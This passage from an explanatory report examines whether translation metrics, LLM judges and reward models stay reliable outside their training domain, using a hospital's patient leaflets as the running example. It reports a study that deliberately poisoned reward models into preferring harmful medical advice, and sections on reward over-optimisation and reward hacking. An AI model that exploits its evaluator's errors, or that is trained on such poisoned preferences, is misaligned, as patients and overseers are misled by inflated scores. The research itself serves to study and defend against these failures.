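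According to the thesis, a label such as "medical" is a poor guide to which text is unfamiliar, because medical datasets range from clinical reports to public health texts. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami therefore defines a domain by where its text comes from. A research abstract on the sensitivity of clinical signs for trachoma has little in common with a leaflet that tells a patient to stop eating at midnight. The hospital's leaflets may be closer to WMT's ordinary text than to the abstracts. If so, COMET would lose less, but only a test on the leaflets could settle this.

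### WMT25: trained metrics lose their lead at home

Three years after the robustness claim, trained metrics fell behind at WMT itself. The 2025 task covered 16 language pairs, many of them new, and its texts included news, short stories, social media posts and speech transcripts. A program chose source texts predicted to be hard to translate. The segments were whole paragraphs, whereas WMT's data up to 2024 had mostly been single sentences. Around 20 translation systems competed in each language pair. Human annotators marked errors and scored most translations from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"), a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA).

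Lavie and colleagues ranked 48 evaluators. The table shows scores for some of them, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The segment-level score is how often the evaluator ordered two translations of the same source as the annotators did, with allowance for ties. The system-level score is soft pairwise accuracy.

| Evaluator | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
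| YiSi-1 | Neural, not trained on ratings | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | String formula | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | Neural, not trained on ratings | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model (OpenAI's o3) | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| COMET-22 | Trained metric | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained metric | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| CometKiwi | Trained metric, no reference | 0.484 | 0.526 |
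| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.352 | 0.833 |

At segment level, the trained metrics scored slightly below methods not trained on human ratings. At system level, they scored far below the large language models and clearly below chrF. A bigger and newer base model did not help. Google built MetricX-25 on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and trained it on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, but it scored about the same as the much smaller COMET-22.

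The organisers suggested several possible causes, including harder and longer texts, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. They also suspected their system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, but replacing it with plain pairwise accuracy hardly changed the ranking. Part of COMET's system-level deficit arose because developers had tuned some translation systems on similar metrics.

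WMT25 is therefore a less controlled test of domain shift than the biomedical study, because several things changed at once. COMET was trained on ratings of single sentences, mostly in well-resourced languages, and WMT25 used it to score paragraphs in Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic. Real deployments also face several changes at once. The hospital could cause a similar shift without changing the subject, by scoring whole leaflets with a metric trained on sentences.

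The winning formulas, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, all need a human reference translation, which the hospital doesn't have for a new leaflet. WMT25 had no references for English to Italian and English to Maasai, and MetricX-25 did relatively well on those pairs at segment level, scoring 0.514 against 0.528 for the leader and 0.496 for GPT-4.1. At system level it was still far behind, with 0.583 against 0.725 for GPT-4.1. The case for a trained metric is therefore stronger for checking individual translations than for comparing suppliers.

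### Missing the worst translations

Translations in an unfamiliar domain can also contain kinds of mistakes that no one rated when the metric was trained. In 2025, some systems produced Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, mixed other languages into Bhojpuri, and wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of the requested Cyrillic. An automatic filter meant to screen systems before human evaluation had flagged no serious problems.

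Lavie and colleagues tested whether evaluators could identify catastrophic translations, which they defined as those the annotators scored below 10 out of 100. For each evaluator, they used the cut-off that gave the highest F1 score. The table shows the resulting F1 scores as percentages, with a second human annotator for comparison.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
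| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| CometKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |

The Arabic F1 scores make the evaluators look better than they were. No evaluator scored below 76%, and many scored exactly that. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, flagging every translation gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p / (1 + p). For Arabic, p was 0.61, which gives 76%, so most evaluators were probably doing little better than flagging everything. The Serbian scores are more informative because catastrophic translations were rare there. The two language models were clearly better at finding them than the trained metrics.

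Even these results are optimistic, since the researchers chose each cut-off using the same translations they tested on. The result for chrF is puzzling, because text in Latin script shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Perhaps many of the worst Serbian translations failed in other ways, or annotators were lenient towards some translations in the wrong script.

The hospital's cheapest remedy is to add simple checks rather than find a better evaluator. A few lines of code can check which alphabet a leaflet uses, and language-identification software can catch many cases of the wrong language. Dialects are harder to check, and a person was far more reliable at this than any of the evaluators.

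Some metrics are also inconsistent across languages. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained metrics tend to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages, because they have learned that such translations are usually worse. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that equally good translations got different scores in different languages. Averaging a metric's scores across languages could therefore give a different result from human judgement. A hospital that sends every leaflet scoring below 0.7 to the nurse might send her too many in one language and too few in another.

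### Did trained metrics recover in 2026?

The task changed again in 2026. WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and named eight as priorities for teams that could not run them all. Annotators now saw three translations of a text side by side, a method called contrastive ESA. References were either produced by people correcting machine translations or selected automatically, whereas earlier organisers had mostly commissioned translations from scratch. Some of the language pairs had no earlier ratings to train on, according to the scoring task's page, also by WMT (2026).

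*Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces some of the official results for the eight priority pairs. The segment-level measure is now a Pearson correlation over score differences between translations that annotators saw together.

| Evaluator | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted language model | 0.736 | 0.924 |
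| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted language model | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Trained metric | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | String formula | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained metric | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | Neural, not trained on ratings | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | Trained metric, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

On these figures, the trained metrics did not recover. COMET-22 caught up with chrF at segment level but stayed behind it at system level. xCOMET-XXL, a trained metric with over ten billion parameters that also marks errors, was worse than COMET-22 at both levels. The language models were best by a wide margin at segment level, where they had been weakest the year before, without using the references.

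The models had improved since 2025, but the change of measure may have contributed too. The WMT25 measure counted only order and ties, so a model that gave many translations the same round score would do badly. A correlation over differences is probably more forgiving, so comparisons within one year are safer than comparisons between years.

The trained metrics in the table are also old. COMET-22 and CometKiwi date from 2022, and xCOMET from 2023. Zheng and colleagues, who were promoting their own judge, left out MetricX. A trained metric with a current base model and recent ratings might have done better. Prompting does not guarantee a good result either. An entry built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older language model, scored 0.510 at segment level, below COMET-22.

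However, good judges no longer have to be huge. The organisers' 2026 findings describe compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators" in their title. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models at system level. This matters to a hospital that cannot send patient documents to an outside company. A hospital that adapts COMET should now check that the result is better than simply prompting a good general judge. Results on WMT's general text don't show which is better for medical leaflets, where a language model may well lose some of its lead.

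Ranking translations well also does not guarantee a good cut-off. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a WMT26 entry that had to label each segment as error-free or not. They had only previous years' ratings to tune it on and could not know how annotators would score under the new method. So they plotted classification quality against the cut-off and looked for a broad plateau, where a slightly wrong cut-off would matter little. In one of their examples, a system with a slightly lower peak had a much wider plateau than its rival. The hospital could use the same method when it uses an evaluator in a new ward, where a cut-off chosen on the old leaflets may no longer fit.

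### Text written for a particular reader

The intended audience can make a domain unfamiliar even when the vocabulary is ordinary. A hospital might want the same instructions translated formally for adults and gently for children. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) asked language models to tailor translations in this way, for example by translating a line as a sarcastic message between friends. Native speakers of five languages rated 160 translations per language, scoring separately how well each one preserved the meaning and how well it suited the purpose.

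The table gives the Pearson correlation of three evaluators' scores with the human ratings of meaning. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, and XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of the xCOMET model tested at WMT26.

| Language | Judge | XCOMET-XL | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
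| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The judge agreed with people much more closely in every language, and in Indonesian even chrF++, a variant of chrF, beat the trained metric. Merx and colleagues also found that traditional metrics often gave translations lower scores because they had been adapted to their readers.

XCOMET and the judge probably disagree most on informal text. Instructions raised the judge's suitability score by 16.5 points out of 100 on conversation and 14.8 on social media comments, but by only 2.5 on how-to text. A metric that penalises changes made to suit the reader will get more wrong as those changes increase. Human scores for meaning and suitability also diverged more often on conversation, differing by more than 20 points on 21% of those translations compared with 12% of all translations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, with the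 comment that the tone was too harsh.

Most patient leaflets are closer to how-to text, so the hospital might see little of this problem until it starts texting teenagers. More ratings would then be of limited help to XCOMET. The judge received the instruction along with the translation, but XCOMET takes only the source, the translation and sometimes a reference, so it can't distinguish a casual sentence that was a mistake from one the hospital had asked for. To fix that, developers would have to change the metric's inputs as well as its training data.

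## Do fine-tuned judges and reward models hold up outside their training domain?

COMET lost most of its lead on biomedical text. Evidence is mixed on whether judges and reward models cope better with unfamiliar material, and much depends on how good the starting model was. They might do better because they usually start from much larger language models already trained on plenty of medical and legal text, whereas COMET is a small model with a narrow job.

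### Four judges on each other's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the open judges JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. The team's final version (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) reached the same main conclusion. The four open judges are LLaMA-type models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. Their developers had tested each judge on data much like its training data and found it about as good as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Huang and colleagues ran every judge on every test.

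| Evaluator | JudgeLM's test (accuracy, %) | PandaLM's test (accuracy, %) | Auto-J's test (agreement, %) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| Prometheus, grading each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

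The worst failures came from a change of format. Prometheus did terribly when it had to choose directly between two answers, and much better when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. The losses were milder where the format stayed the same, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. All four tests consist mainly of general requests, so the table is better evidence about changes of task than changes of subject. Two of them, JudgeLM's and Prometheus's, also use GPT-4's verdicts as the correct answers. Still, a hospital that fine-tuned a judge to compare two drafts should not assume that it can grade a single leaflet.

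LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs, shows more clearly what the judges had learned. In four of its sets, the wrong answer looks better than the right one, for example because it is longer or more fluent. All four judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing on all four sets. On the hardest set they scored 17–23%, while GPT-4 scored 64%. To score that far below 50%, a judge has to choose the better-looking wrong answer fairly consistently.

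The judges had also largely stopped responding to instructions. Auto-J got 58.3% of a set of question-answering examples right with a prompt about factual errors, compared with 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to their old output format. Worked examples in the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82% to 69%, but this is weaker evidence because examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 76% to 65%.

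Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a classifier for that task. To support this, they trained three new models on each judge's data: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdict as text, the same model with a simple numerical output layer instead, and DeBERTa, an older encoder about 20 times smaller that does not generate text. On JudgeLM's test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. DeBERTa fell far behind only on Auto-J's test, where many of the inputs were probably too long for it. On Prometheus's test, the three models' grades correlated with each other at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

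DeBERTa's results are good evidence that these tests don't require a large language model's abilities, so a high score is little evidence that a judge still has them. The results are weaker evidence that the larger judges had lost those abilities, since models trained on the same labels tend to agree anyway. The judges' failure to follow instructions is better evidence of that loss, and it also helps explain why a fine-tuned judge needs retraining when the rubric changes.

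The researchers still found a use for fine-tuned judges. They measured how strongly each judge concentrated its probability on a few words, compared with the model it started from, and treated this as confidence. They sent GPT-4 the half of the cases where the judge was less confident. JudgeLM's average over four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5, against 78.9 for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3, so a good part of the gain came from choosing the right cases to send. The judge was more reliable on cases that resembled its training data, and its probabilities were a partial guide to which cases those were.

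### Fine-tuned judges against their own base models

In a later study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable verdict. They asked whether fine-tuned judges make better judgments and answered "in most cases, yes".

Their test, SAGE, needs no human labels. For each question, a judge compares every pair of six answers twice, once in each order. If it picks answer A in one order and answer B in the other, the pair counts as inconsistent. In the harder half of the test, one model wrote all six answers, so the differences are small. The table shows the percentage of inconsistent pairs for six fine-tuned judges and the models they started from.

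| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69 | 49 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69 | 76 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 53 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 64 |
| Prometheus-7B v2 | Mistral-7B | 77 | 59 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 44 |

Five of the six improved, most by a lot. The researchers blame JudgeLRM-3B's decline on biases in its training data, and think a larger model could be less affected by them.

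This does not contradict Huang's results, because Huang compared fine-tuned judges with GPT-4, while Feng compared each judge with its own base model. Fine-tuning can turn a poor judge into a mediocre one that is still worse than a strong general model. In SAGE, Qwen3-4B, which was not fine-tuned as a judge, had 39% inconsistent pairs, a lower rate than any of the six specialists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 25%.

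A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer. Across thirteen general models, inconsistency closely tracked error rates on LLMBar's adversarial sets, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But that check left out the fine-tuned judges, which, based on Huang's evidence, are the most likely to be consistently wrong. SAGE also didn't test whether a judge trained for one subject works in another.

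### The same training on a small and a large model

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, provide the most useful comparison for a laboratory that already has a strong model. They trained two judges, starting from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Latxa, which is Llama 3.1 with extra training in Basque. The training data were 100,000 answers that GPT models had generated and graded from 1 to 5, plus machine translations of the same data into Spanish and Basque.

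Their in-domain test, RECON, was built the same way as the training data. GPT-4o wrote the grading criteria and then answers meant to deserve each score. The outside test, FLASK, has 2,000 items that people scored. The table gives the correlation with the correct scores in English.

| Model | In domain, before | In domain, after | Outside, before | Outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
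| 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning helped the small model on both tests. It helped the large model in domain and made it clearly worse outside. The pattern was the same in Spanish and Basque. (Elsewhere the paper gives the untrained 70B model 0.52 on the outside test instead of 0.59, which would make the fall smaller but would not reverse it.)

Correlation doesn't capture all of the damage. The large model's mean squared error on the outside test rose from 1.48 to 3.02, so its typical miss grew from about 1.2 points to 1.7 on a five-point scale. The small model's error also rose, from 3.16 to 3.84, even though it ranked answers better than before. These larger errors matter if the hospital applies a fixed cut-off to the scores.

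With each pass through the training data, the large model gave more answers the top score. Its agreement with people improved slightly on conciseness and readability but fell on logical correctness, factuality and harmlessness. This is an especially bad combination for patient leaflets, where accuracy and safety matter most.

Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to judge reliably, so any extra supervision helped, while the large model already judged well and learned to overrate answers. That seems plausible. GPT-4o provided the correct scores for the in-domain test and people provided them for the outside test, so the large model may also have learned to apply the standards of GPT models instead of its own. The subject matter probably mattered less, since both tests cover general instructions.

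A laboratory with a stronger base model has less to gain in domain from fine-tuning (0.10 for the large model here, against 0.32 for the small one) and more general ability to lose. The right baselines are the same model when it is only prompted and the best general model available. GPT-5.2, without fine-tuning, scored 0.84 in domain and 0.68 outside. The fine-tuned 70B model scored 0.06 higher than GPT-5.2 in domain and 0.24 lower outside.

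Adapting a small model looks much more sensible. The fine-tuned 8B model scored slightly higher in domain than the 70B model without fine-tuning, and it costs much less to run. It could be a good choice if the hospital has to run its evaluator on its own machines and only ever scores one kind of leaflet.

These results come from one pair of models and one training recipe, and a gentler recipe might have prevented the larger model's decline. The researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on validation data from the training collection, so a decline on other data could not affect their choice. Many laboratories select models this way and would miss the same problem.

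### Reward models across preference datasets

Reward models raise the same question. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023), Cheng, Xie and colleagues tried to fit a reward model to one group's preferences without losing the general ones. They had no such groups, so they asked ChatGPT to answer 13,000 questions as a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host and a poet. In the business domain, for example, they counted the manager's answer as better than the others.

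They trained the reward model first on general human preferences, then on one of the four domains. The general stage raised average domain accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%, so general and domain preferences did not simply conflict. The domain stage made the model less accurate on general preferences, but two changes reduced this decline. One was to use more varied general data, which lowered domain accuracy by about one point. The other was to add a term to the loss function that trained the model to predict the text of the preferred answer as well as score it. With a weight of 0.1, this term lowered domain accuracy by 0.2 points.

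These results are encouraging, but the task was easy because a reward model can tell a poet from a manager by style alone. The nurse's preferences are about content. Cheng and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023, which had fewer capabilities to lose in fine-tuning than current models do.

Real preference datasets transfer less well. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. For comparison, Le and colleagues also trained strong models on the original labels, and those results are the most relevant to adaptation. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training on each of three datasets of helpful answers.

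| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

In every column, the model trained on that column's dataset scores highest. Models trained on another dataset score between 4 and 12 points lower, although all three datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness. The average loss was 5.2 points across two model families and both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Standard training on a weak model's labels added only about 1.2 points to that loss. Most of the loss therefore came from moving between datasets, and better labels from the original source would not have removed it.

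One result resembles the 70B judge's drop. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, scored 3.5 points higher on HelpSteer3 than a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on half as many of those labels. But on Anthropic Helpful, the larger model scored 58.4% and the smaller one 59.4%. This is one of many combinations, and in most of the others the larger model kept some of its lead.

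The datasets differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference made performance worse. The average preferred answer has 56 tokens (words or parts of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People labelled both datasets, while GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a compound shift. The hospital would also face a compound shift if it bought a reward model from another hospital, which would have different leaflets and different nurses.

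### When the user decides what counts as good

A reward model may also need to adapt when preferences change within a single domain. Adults and children need different translations, and a fixed standard for leaflets would likewise be wrong for some readers.

Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in a set differ in traits such as formality and length, and each has a prompt that makes it the only suitable choice. In one set, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases to check whether the ranking depends on wording.

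The most accurate of the 24 reward-model set-ups was Qwen3-235B, a general model that the researchers prompted to rank all four answers at once. It picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time. The best purpose-built reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and gave the same ranking for all three wordings far more often, at 58%.

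These models had no narrow adaptation, so RMGAP doesn't measure its effect, but it suggests that the usual starting point for adaptation is already fairly rigid. Training on a single nurse's preferences would do even less to make a model like Skywork's account for the intended reader. The absolute numbers deserve some caution because language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and Zhou and Li report no human score on the same task. People might not agree on a single right answer to some of the prompts.

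### Why narrow data leave the rule open

Many different rules can fit the same narrow data. Suppose a nurse compares 1,000 pairs of leaflets from her hospital. In every pair, only the leaflet she prefers tells patients when to call for help, and it is also the longer one. A model trained on these pairs could learn to prefer leaflets that say when to call, or it could learn to prefer longer leaflets. Both rules give the right answer on all 1,000 pairs, so both can reach the same low training loss. Which one the model learns depends on what it already represents and which rule is easier to learn.

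A test set from the same hospital won't distinguish the rules either. They give different answers only when the longer leaflet isn't the safer one, such as when a short leaflet has a clear warning and a long one doesn't. LLMBar's adversarial sets consist of pairs like this, which is why judges that did well on their own tests did so badly on them.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* using 69 pairs of training and test sets. In one initially promising result, a reward model trained on pairs of answers to Python programming questions picked the better answer to American history questions 84% of the time. One plausible explanation is that it had learned to recognise answers that follow the instruction.

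The researchers then wrote examples in which following the instruction conflicts with sounding like a typical person. In a simplified version of one, the user asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The money might tempt a person, and the reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. The reward models generally favoured text that is predictable to a language model. Most good answers are predictable, so favouring such text had worked for both Python and history.

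The 84% was therefore real, but it came partly from the wrong rule. Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark from the 15 hardest cases. Methods that read the model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning on average, but on six of the 15 they were still close to chance or worse. The tests used first-generation LLaMA models, and current ones may well avoid these particular mistakes. The argument about rules that fit equally well still applies to newer models, though a better base model may be more likely to start from a sensible rule.

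It also explains why adding more leaflets from the same wards might not help. Another 5,000 pairs in which the safer leaflet is also the longer one would not distinguish a preference for safety from a preference for length. Fifty pairs in which the safer leaflet is not the longer one could be enough to do so.

### Reward models trained on harmful preferences

A reward model can also apply a rule it has learned too widely. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two strong reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one domain, either medicine or finance, and labelled the harmful answer in every pair as the better one. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor should see the child that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

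They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model so that the reward model couldn't rely on one writer's style. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful answer.

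| Domain of the test pairs | Original model | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Financial | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Home safety | 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| All eight domains | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |

Puri and Prakash made these data bad on purpose. The harmful runs roughly show the most damage that 1,000 pairs can do, for instance if someone tampers with a public reward model. They do not represent ordinary adaptation, in which an expert tries to reward the better answer.

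The mechanism is the same as before, though. The rules "prefer harmful medical advice" and "prefer harmful advice" fit the medical pairs equally well, and the model ended up much closer to the broader one. But on open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, the medical version preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time.

A standard benchmark would have shown little sign of the problem. On RewardBench 2, the medical version lost 5.3 points overall but still scored higher than the other, unmodified reward model in the study. Its safety score fell by 11 points. A careful laboratory might notice that drop, but few would guess from it that the model now preferred harmful advice in most of the domains it had never trained on.

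The politeness control is more relevant to a hospital because it resembles a harmless adaptation. After this training, the sound answer still scored higher than the harmful one in most pairs, but the average gap between them shrank from 37 points to 3. Dividing every score by twelve would change no rankings, but the standard deviation of the gaps shrank proportionally less, from 13.3 to 2.3. The average gap therefore went from 2.8 standard deviations above zero to 1.3. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the harmful answer should now score higher in about 9% of pairs, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

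The model's internals changed in a similar way. A reward model computes its score from a vector for the last token of the text. The vectors for sound and harmful answers were about 28 degrees apart in the original model and about 4 degrees apart after either kind of training. Most of this narrowing had happened by step 10 of 63, when the model still preferred the sound answer in more than 90% of pairs. Harmful training then only had to turn the vectors slightly further to make the model prefer the harmful answer. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the narrowing is necessary for this reversal, and almost all of their results come from single runs on two models from one developer.

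The control was also not entirely harmless. The politer answers tended to be vaguer and left out possible causes of the patient's symptoms, and the harmful answers in the test were often more reassuring. The model may therefore have learned to rate reassuring answers higher. A nurse who prefers leaflets that calm patients could unintentionally teach an evaluator to do the same.

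## Does adaptation make an evaluator easier to exploit?

A hospital that picks the highest-scoring of several leaflet drafts will tend to pick one that its evaluator overrates. Suppose eight drafts are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the winning draft's score will be about 7 points too high. With 1,000 such drafts, it will be about 16 points too high, because the same evaluator has had more chances to make a large error.

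Real drafts differ in quality, so part of a high score is usually deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. The deserved share of a draft's lead over the average is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and error has one of 5, quality accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance in scores. A draft that scores 20 points above average is then about 16 points better than average in quality. A higher score still means a better leaflet on average.

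Optimisation starts to do harm when the evaluator's errors grow as outputs become more unusual. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a policy trained against a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Older metrics had cruder weaknesses. Gehrmann reports that models trained on word-overlap scores learned to produce text that scored well but was not fluent.

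### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before its scores become unreliable. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

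Their measure of optimisation was the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model and grows as the two move apart. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs.

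For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats as an upper bound. True quality peaks at d = a/(2b). The table shows the gain for two invented evaluators, both with a = 1.

| Drafts (n) | d | Gain if b = 0.2 | Gain if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
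| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Quality peaks near n = 1,400 when b = 0.2 but near n = 12 when b = 0.4, and in the second case the entire gain is gone by n = 1,400. A hospital that chooses among eight drafts would benefit from either evaluator and might never notice the difference between them.

Reinforcement learning has different constants and uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The shape of the curve matters more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. According to a survey, *Reward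 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers have since shown that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

The question is then whether adaptation makes b larger. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data, but didn't test adaptation. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more data led to less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not. An adapted evaluator usually starts with some ability to judge, so a thousand comparisons from the nurse may help more than these results suggest.

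Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. If a share p of all answers would suit a given request, the evaluator can at best pick the winner from about 2pM candidates. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so the gain is at most

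σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and K is the KL divergence the laboratory allows. If p is 0.01, then 1,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.5 standard deviations, and 10,000 support at most 3.3. Optimising much beyond K = log(pM) risks exploiting the evaluator's errors without any further real gain.

They tested the predicted effect of more data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidate answers per request. In the main experiment, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. The larger datasets also covered more requests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of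 more data from that of more variety, which matters for a hospital whose extra comparisons would all come from the same wards.

Neither study had people judge the optimised answers, and a gold reward model may share some errors with the models trained on its labels. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

The evaluator's own scores don't show when it is being exploited. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each selected from up to 405 answers per request. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley-Terry selections lowest of the three sets.

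### When translation systems are tuned on metrics

Machine translation offers evidence that includes human ratings. The WMT25 organisers suspected that developers had tuned some competing systems on automatic metrics, so Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level analysis without those systems. They kept mostly general language models and public translation services, which they considered highly unlikely to have been tuned this way.

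| Evaluator | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
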